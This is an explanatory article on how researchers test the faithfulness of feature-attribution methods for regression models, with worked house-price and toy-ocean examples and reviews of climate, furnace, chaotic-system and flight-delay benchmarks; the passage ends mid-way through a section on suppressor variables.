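# Testing whether feature attributions of regression models are faithful

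## What it means to test an explanation of a numerical prediction

A regression model takes a list of inputs, or features, and returns a number, such as the price of a house or the age of the person in a photograph. Anyone can see how a linear formula with three coefficients arrives at its number, but nobody can see how a neural network with millions of parameters does. Users of such a network turn to a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. Researchers call this kind of attribution local because it concerns a single prediction and not the model as a whole.

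Dozens of methods produce these lists, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5. A user with two different lists wants to know which one reflects what the model computes. The data contain correct outputs but no correct contributions to compare the lists against, so researchers have devised indirect tests. Most of this work has been on classifiers, which are models that choose between categories. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) discourages people from applying the classification methods to regression without adapting them.

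### A house price with three features

Take a model f that prices houses, in thousands of euros, from the floor area a in square metres, a going rate q for the location in thousands of euros per square metre, and the age t in years:

f(a, q, t) = 50 + a·q − 2·min(t, 20)

Each year of age lowers the price by 2 thousand euros until the house is 20 years old, and further years have no effect. The house to explain, x, has 120 square metres, a rate of 3 and an age of 30, so f(x) = 50 + 360 − 40 = 370. An attribution also needs a reference point, x′, which here is a house of 100 square metres with a rate of 2 and an age of 10. The model prices it at 230, and the attribution has to divide the difference of 140 thousand euros among area, location and age. Real models are rarely this easy to read, but a short formula lets the reader check every number below by hand.

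Suppose the house sold for 395. That is the true output, usually written y, and it is in the data. An attribution explains the model's prediction, 370, whether or not that prediction is accurate. *Explanation methods for regression tasks*, a bachelor's thesis by Boers, describes an age-prediction network that estimated a 35-year-old's age as 96 from a photograph. A faithful attribution for that photograph has to account for the 96.

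A sales register records the price a house sold for, but not how much of the model's prediction of 370 thousand came from the location. Collecting more sales would not supply that number, because it is a property of f rather than of the house. A correct list of contributions (a known attribution) is available only when someone has built the function or the data to provide it.

### What changes without a class

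Many tests of explanations use the label that a classifier predicts. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure the probability that a second input with the same explanation also gets the same predicted label. Two predictions from a regression model are almost never exactly equal, so the same measure would require someone to choose a tolerance, such as a number of euros for house prices.

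A tester also knows from the label which way the output should move. Hiding the cat in a photograph, for example, should lower the score for "cat". For the house, replacing its area with the reference value lowers the predicted price from 370 to 310, while replacing its age raises the price to 390. Both features matter, so a test that counted only decreases would wrongly mark age as a mistake. Users may also want to know why a prediction is low, such as why a house is priced at 180 and not 230.

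*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for outputs between 0 and 1 and advises using a reference point whose prediction is close to zero, such as an all-black image. The contributions then add up to roughly the output itself, so the reference point hardly affects how they are read. In the house example, however, the model predicts a price of 230 for the reference house, and 50 even for an input of three zeros, which describes a new house of no size on worthless land. The reference value is the output relative to which the user wants the explanation, and here changing it can change the whole answer.

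Attributions for a regression model have units. The contributions of area, location and age to a predicted house price are positive or negative sums of money, and a seller might act on them. Letzgus and colleagues observe that benchmarks for classification usually check only which features matter most or in what order. An attribution can get that order right and still be wrong by tens of thousands of euros. Turning the prediction into a class does not help much. Letzgus and colleagues point out that P, tanh(P − 1000) + 1000 and P²/1000 all cross 1,000 at P = 1,000, so the label "above 1,000" is the same for all three functions, even though they return very different prices away from that point.

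### The methods under test

The methods below recur throughout the literature on testing. In the formulas, φᵢ is the contribution of feature i and d is the number of features.

Occlusion is the plainest. It replaces one feature by its reference value and records the change:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

For the house, occlusion gives 60 for area, 120 for location and −20 for age. These total 160, which is 20 more than the amount to be shared out. The surplus comes from an interaction, an effect of changing several inputs together that is not the sum of their separate effects. The 20 extra square metres are each worth 1 thousand more at the higher rate, and occlusion counts that 20 thousand twice, once for area and once for location.

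Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging. Start from the reference house, switch the features to their values in x one at a time, note what each switch adds, and average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the prediction when the features in S have their values from x and the rest have their values from x′. Area adds 40 if it changes before location and 60 if it changes after, so it gets the average, 50. By the same reasoning, location gets 110 and age gets −20. An exact calculation for d inputs needs 2^d evaluations of v, which Letzgus and colleagues consider infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 inputs. Users may define v differently, for example by averaging over many reference houses. *mSHAP* (2021) similarly writes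 a prediction as the model's average prediction plus one Shapley-based value per input.

Kernel SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), reaches the same values by regression. A mask z is a string of ones and zeros, where a one keeps the feature's value from x and a zero substitutes the reference. Kernel SHAP fits the additive formula g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ to the model's outputs on many masks, by least squares, with weights

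π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|) ]

where |z| counts the ones and C(d, |z|) is the number of masks with that many. The weight is infinite for the all-ones and all-zeros masks, which forces g to match f(x) and f(x′) exactly. Fitted to every mask, the coefficients are the Shapley values; in practice the method samples masks and approximates them.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* for classifiers, also fits a simple model g around one prediction, but with other weights. It minimises

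Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's output on the masked input, πₓ gives more weight to masks that stay close to x, and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the attribution. With equal weights on all eight masks of the house, the coefficients are again 50, 110 and −20, but the intercept is 225, so g returns 365 where the model returns 370. Stronger weight on the masks near x pulls the first two coefficients towards the 60 and 120 of occlusion.

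Other methods use derivatives. The gradient is simply

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

and it measures sensitivity, meaning how fast the output changes with a small change in an input. That is a different quantity from the input's contribution. Letzgus and colleagues show the difference on a linear model, where the sensitivity to feature i is its weight wᵢ, the same for every input, while the contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). On the house the gradient is 3 thousand euros per square metre, 120 thousand per unit of the location rate, and 0 per year of age. At 30 years another year costs nothing, although age has taken 20 thousand off relative to the reference house. (Confusingly, Sundararajan and colleagues give the name Sensitivity to an axiom that the gradient breaks in just this way: a feature whose change alone alters the output must receive a non-zero attribution.) The gradient is also blind to the level of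 the prediction, since, as Dasgupta and colleagues note, it fixes a function only up to an added constant. A model that priced every house 100 thousand higher would have the same gradients.

Input×Gradient multiplies the two:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For the house, the estimates are 360, 360 and 0, which add up to nearly twice the price.

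Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from x′ to x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Along that line, the location rate averages 2.5, so the 20 extra square metres get an attribution of 20 × 2.5 = 50. The area averages 110, so the one extra unit of rate gets 110. The gradient for age is −2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages −1, and the 20 years of age get −20.

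Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works on neural networks, so it has no row in the table below. It starts from the output and passes it backward, layer by layer, to the inputs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ ) · Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the share that neuron k received from the layer above, and zⱼₖ is what neuron j in the layer below contributed to the activation of k. The inputs' shares add up to f(x), not to f(x) − f(x′). Letzgus and colleagues note that this holds only if the network has no bias terms or the rule leaves them out.

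| Method | Area | Location | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 60 | 120 | −20 | 160 |
| Shapley values, Kernel SHAP on all masks | 50 | 110 | −20 | 140 |
| LIME, equal weights | 50 | 110 | −20 | 140 |
| Gradient | 3 | 120 | 0 | no common unit |
| Input×Gradient | 360 | 360 | 0 | 720 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 | 110 | −20 | 140 |

### Why the right sum proves little

Several rows add up to 140, the difference between the two predictions. This property is completeness:

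φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness is clearly worth having for numerical predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums, where the score matters as an amount and not just for picking the top label. An attribution that leaves part of the premium unexplained, or counts part of it twice, explains the premium poorly.

But completeness is weak evidence of faithfulness. With three features, one can choose any two attributions and set the third to give the required sum, so (140, 0, 0) and (−500, 600, 40) are both complete. Letzgus and colleagues note in a footnote that rescaling makes any attribution complete. In the house example, multiplying the Input×Gradient row by 140/720 gives (70, 70, 0), a complete attribution in which age contributes nothing, even though age affected the prediction. Completeness determines the attribution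 only when x and x′ differ in a single feature, which must then account for the whole difference.

Well-motivated methods can also be complete and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with reference point (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to the first input, and Shapley values assign half to each. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". Axioms have not settled the disagreement either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is unique, and offer new characterisations from different sets of axioms. So even when the formula is fully known, there is not always a single correct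 way to divide the change among the inputs, and a test that relies on known answers depends on how someone chose to define them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what people already believe about the subject. An estate agent convinced that size sells houses might well prefer (110, 50, −20) to (50, 110, −20). The first list is complete and plausible, but it doesn't reflect what the model computes.

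Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. The paper illustrates this with an invented system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they learn that highlighted punctuation means an error, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. The same objection applies to checking attributions against human-provided labels, which reflect people's view of what the model should have used.

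A small experiment by Boers suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Participants saw pairs of heat maps for the age-prediction network and chose the one that better explained the predicted age. Integrated Gradients got the most votes, though not by a significant margin. Guided Backpropagation (a gradient variant that discards negative gradients) did best in a deletion test, and LIME did best in an insertion test. The votes would have been a poor substitute for either test, though one student project with one network is too little evidence to rank the methods.

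Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Three numbers cannot fully describe a nonlinear function, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find a counterexample, and they would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and region of inputs. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) separates two parts of faithfulness, getting the sign of a feature's effect right and getting its size right. Its definition of the sign, written for classifiers, concerns small changes around x. The −20 for age would fail by that standard because the price is flat at 30 years, although it is exactly right as an account of the difference from a ten-year-old house.

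Testers cannot observe the correct attribution directly, so they use proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests in 2017 because, in every one they could think of, a bad score might come from the attribution, from a misbehaving model, or from the unnatural inputs the test created. Later work has tried to separate these causes with three kinds of test. In a known-answer test, researchers build the function or the data so that they know the correct contributions, and compare the attribution with them. In a perturbation test, they alter or remove the features that the attribution ranks highest and measure how the output, or the accuracy of a retrained model, responds. In a consistency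 check, they look at whether the attribution changes when it should, for instance after they scramble the model's learned weights, and stays the same when it should.

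## A synthetic climate problem and a simulated furnace with known answers

A known-answer test needs a function whose contributions someone can write down. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes built one for climate science in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021; journal version 2022). Climate scientists train neural networks to predict a regional quantity, such as rainfall, from a world map of sea surface temperatures. They then use an attribution to see which parts of the ocean drove the prediction, and usually check only whether the result is physically plausible. Mamalakis and colleagues replaced the real climate with a formula, so they could compute the correct contribution of every point in the ocean.

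### A target made of 458 local functions

The inputs are a million synthetic maps of monthly sea temperature. Each map has 458 points on a 10-by-10-degree grid, and the value at each point is an anomaly, the departure from the usual temperature there for the season. Mamalakis and colleagues drew the maps from a multivariate normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same correlations as observed sea temperatures, so neighbouring points tend to be warm or cold together.

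The output is an invented regional climate variable:

F(X) = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈)

Each local function Cᵢ depends on the temperature at only one point, so F is additively separable. Each Cᵢ is piecewise linear, with five bends and therefore six slopes, and equals zero when the anomaly is zero. The slopes are random, but they too follow the observed spatial correlations, so neighbouring points have similar functions. Because a point can have different slopes for warm and cold anomalies, F can imitate the real climate, in which an unusually warm tropical Pacific (El Niño) and an unusually cold one (La Niña) do not have equal and opposite effects.

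The reference point is a map of zeros, an ocean at its usual temperature everywhere. The known attribution is then simply the value of each local function:

φᵢ = Cᵢ(xᵢ)

Occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all attribute Cᵢ(xᵢ) to point i when applied to F itself. Setting xᵢ to zero removes Cᵢ(xᵢ) from the sum, whatever values the other points have, so occlusion and Shapley values agree. Integrated Gradients integrates the slope of Cᵢ from 0 to xᵢ, which gives the same amount. An additive target therefore avoids the differences between methods that arise with functions such as the smaller of two inputs.

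### Three points by hand

A toy ocean with three points shows what the benchmark measures. At point A, the output rises by 2 per degree up to an anomaly of 1 degree, and falls by 1 per degree beyond that. At point B, it rises by 3 per degree below zero and by 1 per degree above zero. At point C, it rises by 4 per degree throughout. On the map to explain, A is 2 degrees warmer than usual, B is 1 degree colder and C is 1 degree warmer. The known contributions are

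C_A(2) = 2·1 − 1·1 = 1

C_B(−1) = 3·(−1) = −3

C_C(1) = 4·1 = 4

and the output is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2.

| Attribution | A | B | C | Sum | Correlation with known contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known contributions | 1 | −3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | 1 | −3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient | −2 | −3 | 4 | −1 | 0.89 |
| Gradient | −1 | 3 | 4 | not a sum of contributions | 0.11 |

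The gradient is positive at B because warmer water there would raise the output, but the water at B is cold and lowers the output by 3. Input×Gradient gives the correct attribution for B but not for A, because it assumes that the slope at 2 degrees holds down to zero.

The last column uses the benchmark's own score, the correlation between an attribution and the known contributions across all points of a map. Multiplying every contribution in a row by 100, or adding the same amount to each, would not change the score. Input×Gradient scores 0.89 here even though its contributions add up to −1 and the output is 2. The benchmark can therefore show that an attribution has the right pattern over the ocean, but not that its amounts are right.

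### What the explanations of the network scored

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps and kept 100,000 for testing. The network's R², the share of the output's variance that the predictions account for, was slightly above 99% on the test maps. A linear regression on the same data reached 65%. The researchers then explained the network's prediction for every test map, correlated each explanation with the known attribution, and averaged the correlations.

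The average correlation was about 0.8 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP-z (the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation). It was almost zero for Gradient and for Smooth Gradient, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On one map, where the true output was 0.0660 and the network predicted 0.0802, the correlations for these two methods were −0.08 and −0.10. Both had the wrong sign in the eastern tropical Pacific and over the tropical Atlantic, as the gradient did at point B.

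The four good scores are not independent, because all four methods amount to multiplying the input by some version of a gradient. Input×Gradient and LRP-z are equivalent in a network like this one, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

A variant of LRP called α1β0 did worse, and in an instructive way. It uses only positive contributions when it passes the output back from one layer to the next:

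Rⱼ = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ ) · Rₖ

Here zⱼₖ⁺ equals zⱼₖ when zⱼₖ is positive and zero otherwise. The fraction is never negative, so each input's attribution either has the same sign as the prediction or is zero. For the map with the positive prediction, the variant marked the whole Atlantic as a positive contributor, although its true contribution was negative. For a map with a negative prediction, it returned no positive contributions.

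When Mamalakis and colleagues applied a rule built on positive contributions to a linear model, it left out the inputs that lowered the output, as expected, but it did not leave them out when applied to the network. This is probably because an input can affect a network's output by more than one route. For example, warm water at one point can raise the output by 1 through one hidden unit and lower it by 3 through another. Its net effect is −2, but the rule follows only the route that raises the output and reports a positive contribution. This cannot happen in a linear model, where each input has a single route to the output. Across the test maps, the rule's results matched the absolute size of the known contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone, which confirms that the rule had mixed the signs.

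These results are useful to someone who wants contributions, because they show that a raw gradient should not be read as one and reveal a defect in α1β0 that could easily be missed in a plausible-looking map.

### The known answer belongs to the formula, not to the network

The score of 0.8 is harder to interpret than the near-zero scores. Occlusion would score exactly 1 on F, as the derivation above shows, and so would Integrated Gradients. The shortfall must come from the difference between F and the function the network learned, usually written F̂, because the attributions explain F̂ but are scored against the known answer for F.

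Mamalakis and colleagues demonstrated the effect by also applying Input×Gradient to the linear regression. The average correlation was about 0.55, compared with 0.8 for the network, and they attribute the difference solely to how well each model had captured F. For a linear model, Input×Gradient gives the exact contributions relative to zero, so the attribution is perfectly faithful to the model and the lower score reflects the model's errors rather than a fault in the explanation.

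Such errors can occur even with an R² above 99%, because sea temperatures at neighbouring points rise and fall together, and a network can shift weight between neighbours with almost no effect on its predictions. Suppose the formula contains 3x₁ + x₂, the two points always have the same anomaly, and the network learns 2x₁ + 2x₂. Its predictions are correct on every such map. But when both anomalies are 1, the known contributions are 3 and 1, while a faithful attribution of the network is 2 and 2. Occlusion adds a complication, because it sets one point to zero and leaves its neighbours warm, and few training maps look like that. Mamalakis and colleagues do not break down the missing 0.2, but correlated inputs probably account for much of it.

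To narrow the gap between the network and F, they generated a million maps, far more than real records supply, and they consider the comparison fair only if the network is close to F. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, set the same condition for a follow-up that used image classifiers. A close fit reduces the problem but doesn't show how much of it remains. It also leaves open whether Input×Gradient is as good as Integrated Gradients. On F, Input×Gradient would do worse wherever a local function bends between 0 and xᵢ. The network's errors may have hidden that difference, or the bends may matter little on average.

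A cleaner design explains the formula itself before explaining a network trained on it. (Hand-built models go further and dispense with training altogether.) Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, did this with small synthetic images. In one set, the target depends on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains, and in the other on how many circles it has of each of three brightness levels. One of their targets is

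F = 0.55·sin(π/2 · g₁) + 0.27·sin(π/2 · g₂) + 0.18·sin(π/2 · g₃)

where each g is the count of one pattern, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Another target leaves out the sines and is linear. They applied LIME with every combination of hidden objects, and measured how far its maps lay from the known answer with the earth mover's distance, which is the work needed to turn one map into the other (0 for identical maps and 1 at worst).

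| Target and images | Distance when explaining the formula | Distance when explaining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sines, shapes | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| Sines, brightness | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| Linear, shapes | 0.047 | 0.073 |
| Linear, brightness | 0.038 | 0.085 |

The first column of distances contains no model error because there is no trained model. Moving to the network increased the distance in all four cases and roughly doubled it for the brightness images. A tester should hesitate to blame that increase on LIME.

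Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use their results differently, in an argument that is circular. They concluded that LIME was accurate because it was close to their known answer, and then that the known answer was correct because it was close to LIME. They also treat the three weights as the correct importance of each pattern, although in the formula with sines a pattern's contribution also depends on its count. The design is still valuable because it measures the two kinds of error separately.

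### What an additive target leaves out

In the house-price example, occlusion counted the interaction between area and location twice. It cannot make this error in the ocean benchmark, whose function is additive, meaning that no point changes the effect of another. So occlusion's good score there doesn't show that it handles interactions correctly, and the benchmark cannot test this for other methods either. Mamalakis and colleagues chose an additive function because it makes the contributions indisputable, but they acknowledge that it may not represent more complex physical problems.

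The benchmark also fixes the reference point at zero. A different reference map r changes the known attribution to Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(rᵢ). If point A in the toy ocean is 1 degree warm on the reference map, its known contribution becomes C_A(2) − C_A(1) = 1 − 2 = −1 instead of +1, even though the function and the explained map are the same.

The same group took up this problem in *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022). They used 80 runs of one climate model, simulating past and future climate. They trained a small network to take one run's map for a given year and estimate that year's global mean temperature, averaged over the runs. Its average error on test data was about 0.07°C. For one simulated map of the year 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction with four reference maps.

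| Reference map | Prediction for it | Difference to explain | Where the main contributions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | between 55° south and 55° north, and part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, North Pacific and Southern Ocean |

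With the zero map as the reference point, the attribution explains why the Earth is not at freezing point, and most of the credit goes to the warm low latitudes. With the 1850–1880 average, it explains recent warming, and the Himalayas become one of the most important regions. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a reference point, so the choice of reference mattered far more than the choice between these two methods. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the methods agreed closely because the network was simple and the task nearly linear, so they may not agree as closely on models with strong interactions.

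This experiment shows that a fair comparison must give every method the same reference point. Input×Gradient and LRP use a zero reference unless someone modifies them, so a tester who compares them with a method that uses the 1850–1880 average will mistake the effect of different reference points for a difference in quality. The experiment has no known attribution to compare the eight maps with, and it does not show that any of them is faithful.

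### A furnace whose known answer is a derivative

An electric arc furnace melts metal, and its operators care about how much carbon ends up in the steel. In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) used a chemical simulation of this type of furnace to generate about 10,000 samples, varying inputs such as the oxygen supply, arc power and carbon injection rate. They had rewritten the simulator so that software could differentiate it automatically, so they could also compute the derivative of the carbon content with respect to each input.

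Those derivatives are the known answer. They measure sensitivity, and not how much of the present carbon content each input accounts for.

Kantz and colleagues trained three kinds of model on data with increasing noise in the inputs: a linear regression, a group of four small neural networks, and LightGBM, which sums the predictions of many decision trees. They explained the predictions with five methods. Three estimate sensitivity: the gradient, a smooth gradient averaged over ten neighbouring samples, and a local version of accumulated local effects (ALE), which also averages derivatives over similar samples. The other two were LIME and SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods. They repeated the tests on a toy polynomial with two inputs.

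Their scoring rule has three steps. It multiplies each method's number for a feature by the value of that feature, and does the same to the simulator's derivatives. It then rescales each list so that the smallest entry is 0 and the largest is 1. The score for one sample is

s = 1 − (1/d) · Σ ( w̄ᵢ − w̄ᵢ* )²

where w̄ᵢ is the rescaled number from the method and w̄ᵢ* the rescaled number from the simulator. A perfect match scores 1. With random data in place of real inputs, most scores fell near 0.55, which Kantz and colleagues treat as the floor. The floor is not firm, however. The neural networks, after training on pure noise, still reached about 0.75 with the sensitivity methods, though the results varied widely.

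The sensitivity methods did best, especially the smooth gradient and ALE applied to LightGBM, which did well even with noisy training data. Where a model predicted poorly, its explanations usually scored poorly too. LIME and SHAP failed to recover the derivatives, even on the toy polynomial without noise. Kantz and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are unsuitable for describing how the output responds to an input, but acknowledge that their metric favours methods designed to measure sensitivity.

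The multiplication favours derivatives over SHAP values more than it first appears. Multiplying a derivative by the feature's value gives Input×Gradient, an estimate of a contribution. A SHAP value is already a contribution, so multiplying it by the feature's value gives a number with no obvious meaning. In the house example, the derivatives for area, location and age are 3, 120 and 0, and the feature values are 120, 3 and 30. The rule turns the derivatives into 360, 360 and 0, which rescale to 1, 1 and 0. It turns the Shapley values of 50, 110 and −20 into 6,000, 330 and −600, which rescale to 1, 0.14 and 0 and score 0.75. Without the multiplication, the Shapley values would have scored 0.93.

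The score depends on the unit of measurement. If the area is given in thousands of square metres, the score rises from 0.75 to 0.96, although the model's prices and the Shapley values stay the same. Rescaling also hides signs, so age gets 0 in both lists even though its derivative is zero and its Shapley value is minus 20 thousand euros. It is hard to say how much these quirks affected SHAP and LIME on the furnace data, but their poor scores there are weak evidence against either method.

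The gap between formula and model is sharper here because LightGBM predicts in steps, with each decision tree returning the same number for a whole range of inputs. Its exact derivative is therefore zero except at the jumps, so Kantz and colleagues had to estimate gradients from finite differences. Averaging over neighbours smooths the steps and brings the estimate closer to the simulator. That helps an engineer who wants to understand the furnace, but it moves the estimate away from the model's literal derivative. A little noise in the training data also raised the LightGBM scores for all the sensitivity methods. The explanation methods had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the model.

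### The same gradient, right or wrong

Gradients failed on the ocean maps and did well on the furnace. The toy ocean shows how the choice of known answer can produce both verdicts. With the contributions 1, −3 and 4 as the truth, the gradient has a correlation of 0.11 and Integrated Gradients has 1. With the derivatives −1, 3 and 4 as the truth, the gradient has a correlation of 1 and Integrated Gradients has 0.11. Neither list of numbers has changed. (The published results conflict less than this, since the furnace scoring turned every gradient into Input×Gradient, which also did well on the ocean maps.)

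Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, made the choice of truth the subject of an experiment. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a famous set of equations for chaotic motion:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The products xz and xy are interactions, which the ocean benchmark lacks. A neural network learned to forecast x, y and z a short time ahead, with an R² of 0.9999. Because the equations are known exactly, Higgs and colleagues could differentiate the true forecast and build three reference attributions from the derivative. The first is the derivative itself, for comparison with the gradient. The second multiplies the derivative by the current state, for comparison with Input×Gradient and LRP. The third accumulates the derivative along a path from a reference point, for comparison with Integrated Gradients and Shapley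 values.

They scored each method against all three references. When the method and the reference matched, the magnitudes of their attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99, excluding the α1β0 variant of LRP. The correlation fell to 0.19 to 0.33 when they did not match. The share of signs that agreed, a cruder score, was 0.90 to 1.00 for matched pairs and still 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones, so a tester who looked only at signs could miss that the method and the reference measured different things.

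Each reference applies a method's own formula to the true equations instead of the network. A high matched score therefore shows that the network has closely reproduced the equations, but not which formula best accounts for a contribution. Input×Gradient can score high here with the same calculation that gives −2 instead of 1 at point A. Higgs and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling each reference a ground truth only for the methods it was built to match.

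Most surprisingly, in six of the seven matched comparisons, the explanations agreed better with the physics in regions where the system stretches small errors strongly in one direction, even though forecasts there were slightly worse. In the calm regions, the network forecast well, but its derivatives were further from the true ones. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network can get the derivatives wrong and still predict accurately. For the plain gradient, the attribution method cannot have caused the mismatch, since the gradient is the exact derivative of the network. Even when a network has an R² of 0.9999, it is not safe to assume that its derivatives match those of the equations.

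### Reference attributions for flight delays

Most real regression problems have neither a formula nor a simulator. *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to obtain reference attributions for such problems. The task was to predict how late a flight will take off, and the source data were 7.6 million European flight records from 2019 with 42 features.

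They first made a synthetic version of the data. They grouped the flights into six clusters, picked 300 flights from each, and made 100 copies of each flight with small random changes to its continuous features, which gave 180,000 synthetic flights. They drew the delay of each synthetic flight at random from the range of its cluster, so the features do not determine the delay within a cluster. The procedure never specifies how much each feature contributed, so the synthetic data have no known attribution.

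The reference attributions come from a further step called additive case-based reasoning, or AddCBR. Case-based reasoning predicts a new case from similar old ones. Islam and colleagues trained XGBoost, another model made of decision trees, and took from it one overall importance weight ωⱼ for each feature. AddCBR uses those weights to find the three most similar flights, predicts the average of their delays, ŷ, and divides that prediction among the features:

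φⱼ = ŷ · xⱼωⱼ / Σₖ xₖωₖ

A feature's contribution should not depend on its unit of measurement, but it does when a prediction is divided among features in proportion to value times weight. For example, if the predicted delay is 12 minutes and two features have values 30 and 10 and weights 0.2 and 0.6, both products are 6 and each feature gets 6 minutes. If the first feature is a time in minutes and is recorded in seconds instead, its value becomes 1,800 and its product 360. With the same weights and prediction, the first feature now gets 11.8 minutes and the second gets 0.2.

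The formula has other awkward properties. If all the feature values are positive, every feature gets a positive contribution to a positive delay, even one that makes flights leave earlier. The contributions also add up to the whole predicted delay, whereas SHAP values add up to the difference between that prediction and an average one.

Islam and colleagues defend AddCBR as a reference partly because its predictions never differed from those of XGBoost by more than 1.22 minutes. But the ocean benchmark and the Lorenz network both showed that models can predict almost equally well and still weigh their inputs differently. Islam and colleagues also point out that AddCBR ranks features similarly within each cluster and over the whole data set. But a formula that applies the same weights to every flight will tend to do that, whether or not the model relies on different features for different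 flights.

They also multiplied features by two to six and recorded how much the XGBoost prediction changed. The five features that AddCBR ranked highest changed it by 27.0% on average, and the five it ranked lowest by 15.9%. This is evidence about the model itself, and it suggests that AddCBR's ranking is not arbitrary. But SHAP's ranking gave 27.0% and 16.0%, so on the only direct test of both, AddCBR did no better than SHAP, even though it was supposed to be the ground truth for judging SHAP.

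With AddCBR as the reference, SHAP's rankings scored 0.852 on average and LIME's 0.844 in normalised discounted cumulative gain, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for agreement at the top of the list. The gap is about a fifth of the standard deviation between flights. Even a poor ranking can score high on this measure. If three features have relevances of 3, 2 and 1, ranking them in reverse order still scores 0.79. Without a random ranking's score for comparison, we can't tell whether 0.852 means close agreement or very little.

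These reference attributions therefore come from another model, AddCBR, and a scoring rule built on them only measures agreement with that model's attributions. They also don't faithfully describe how AddCBR makes its own predictions. If a feature's value rises slightly and the three nearest flights stay the same, AddCBR predicts the same delay, but its formula attributes a larger share of that delay to the feature.

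## Small known functions on which attribution scores mislead

The ocean and furnace benchmarks left some doubt about what the trained models had learned. Researchers can read a two-input formula in full, which removes that doubt, but they still disagree about its correct attribution because they disagree about what it means for a feature to matter.

### Flour in a bowl

A kitchen scale weighs flour in a bowl, and a model has to predict the weight of the flour alone. Let z be the weight of the flour and d the weight of the bowl, both in grams above or below their averages, and let the two be independent. The model receives the combined weight x₁ and the bowl's weight x₂:

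y = z

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂

The model always predicts z exactly. It needs x₂ to do this, even though the bowl's weight alone carries no information about the flour, since heavy bowls hold no more flour on average than light ones. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

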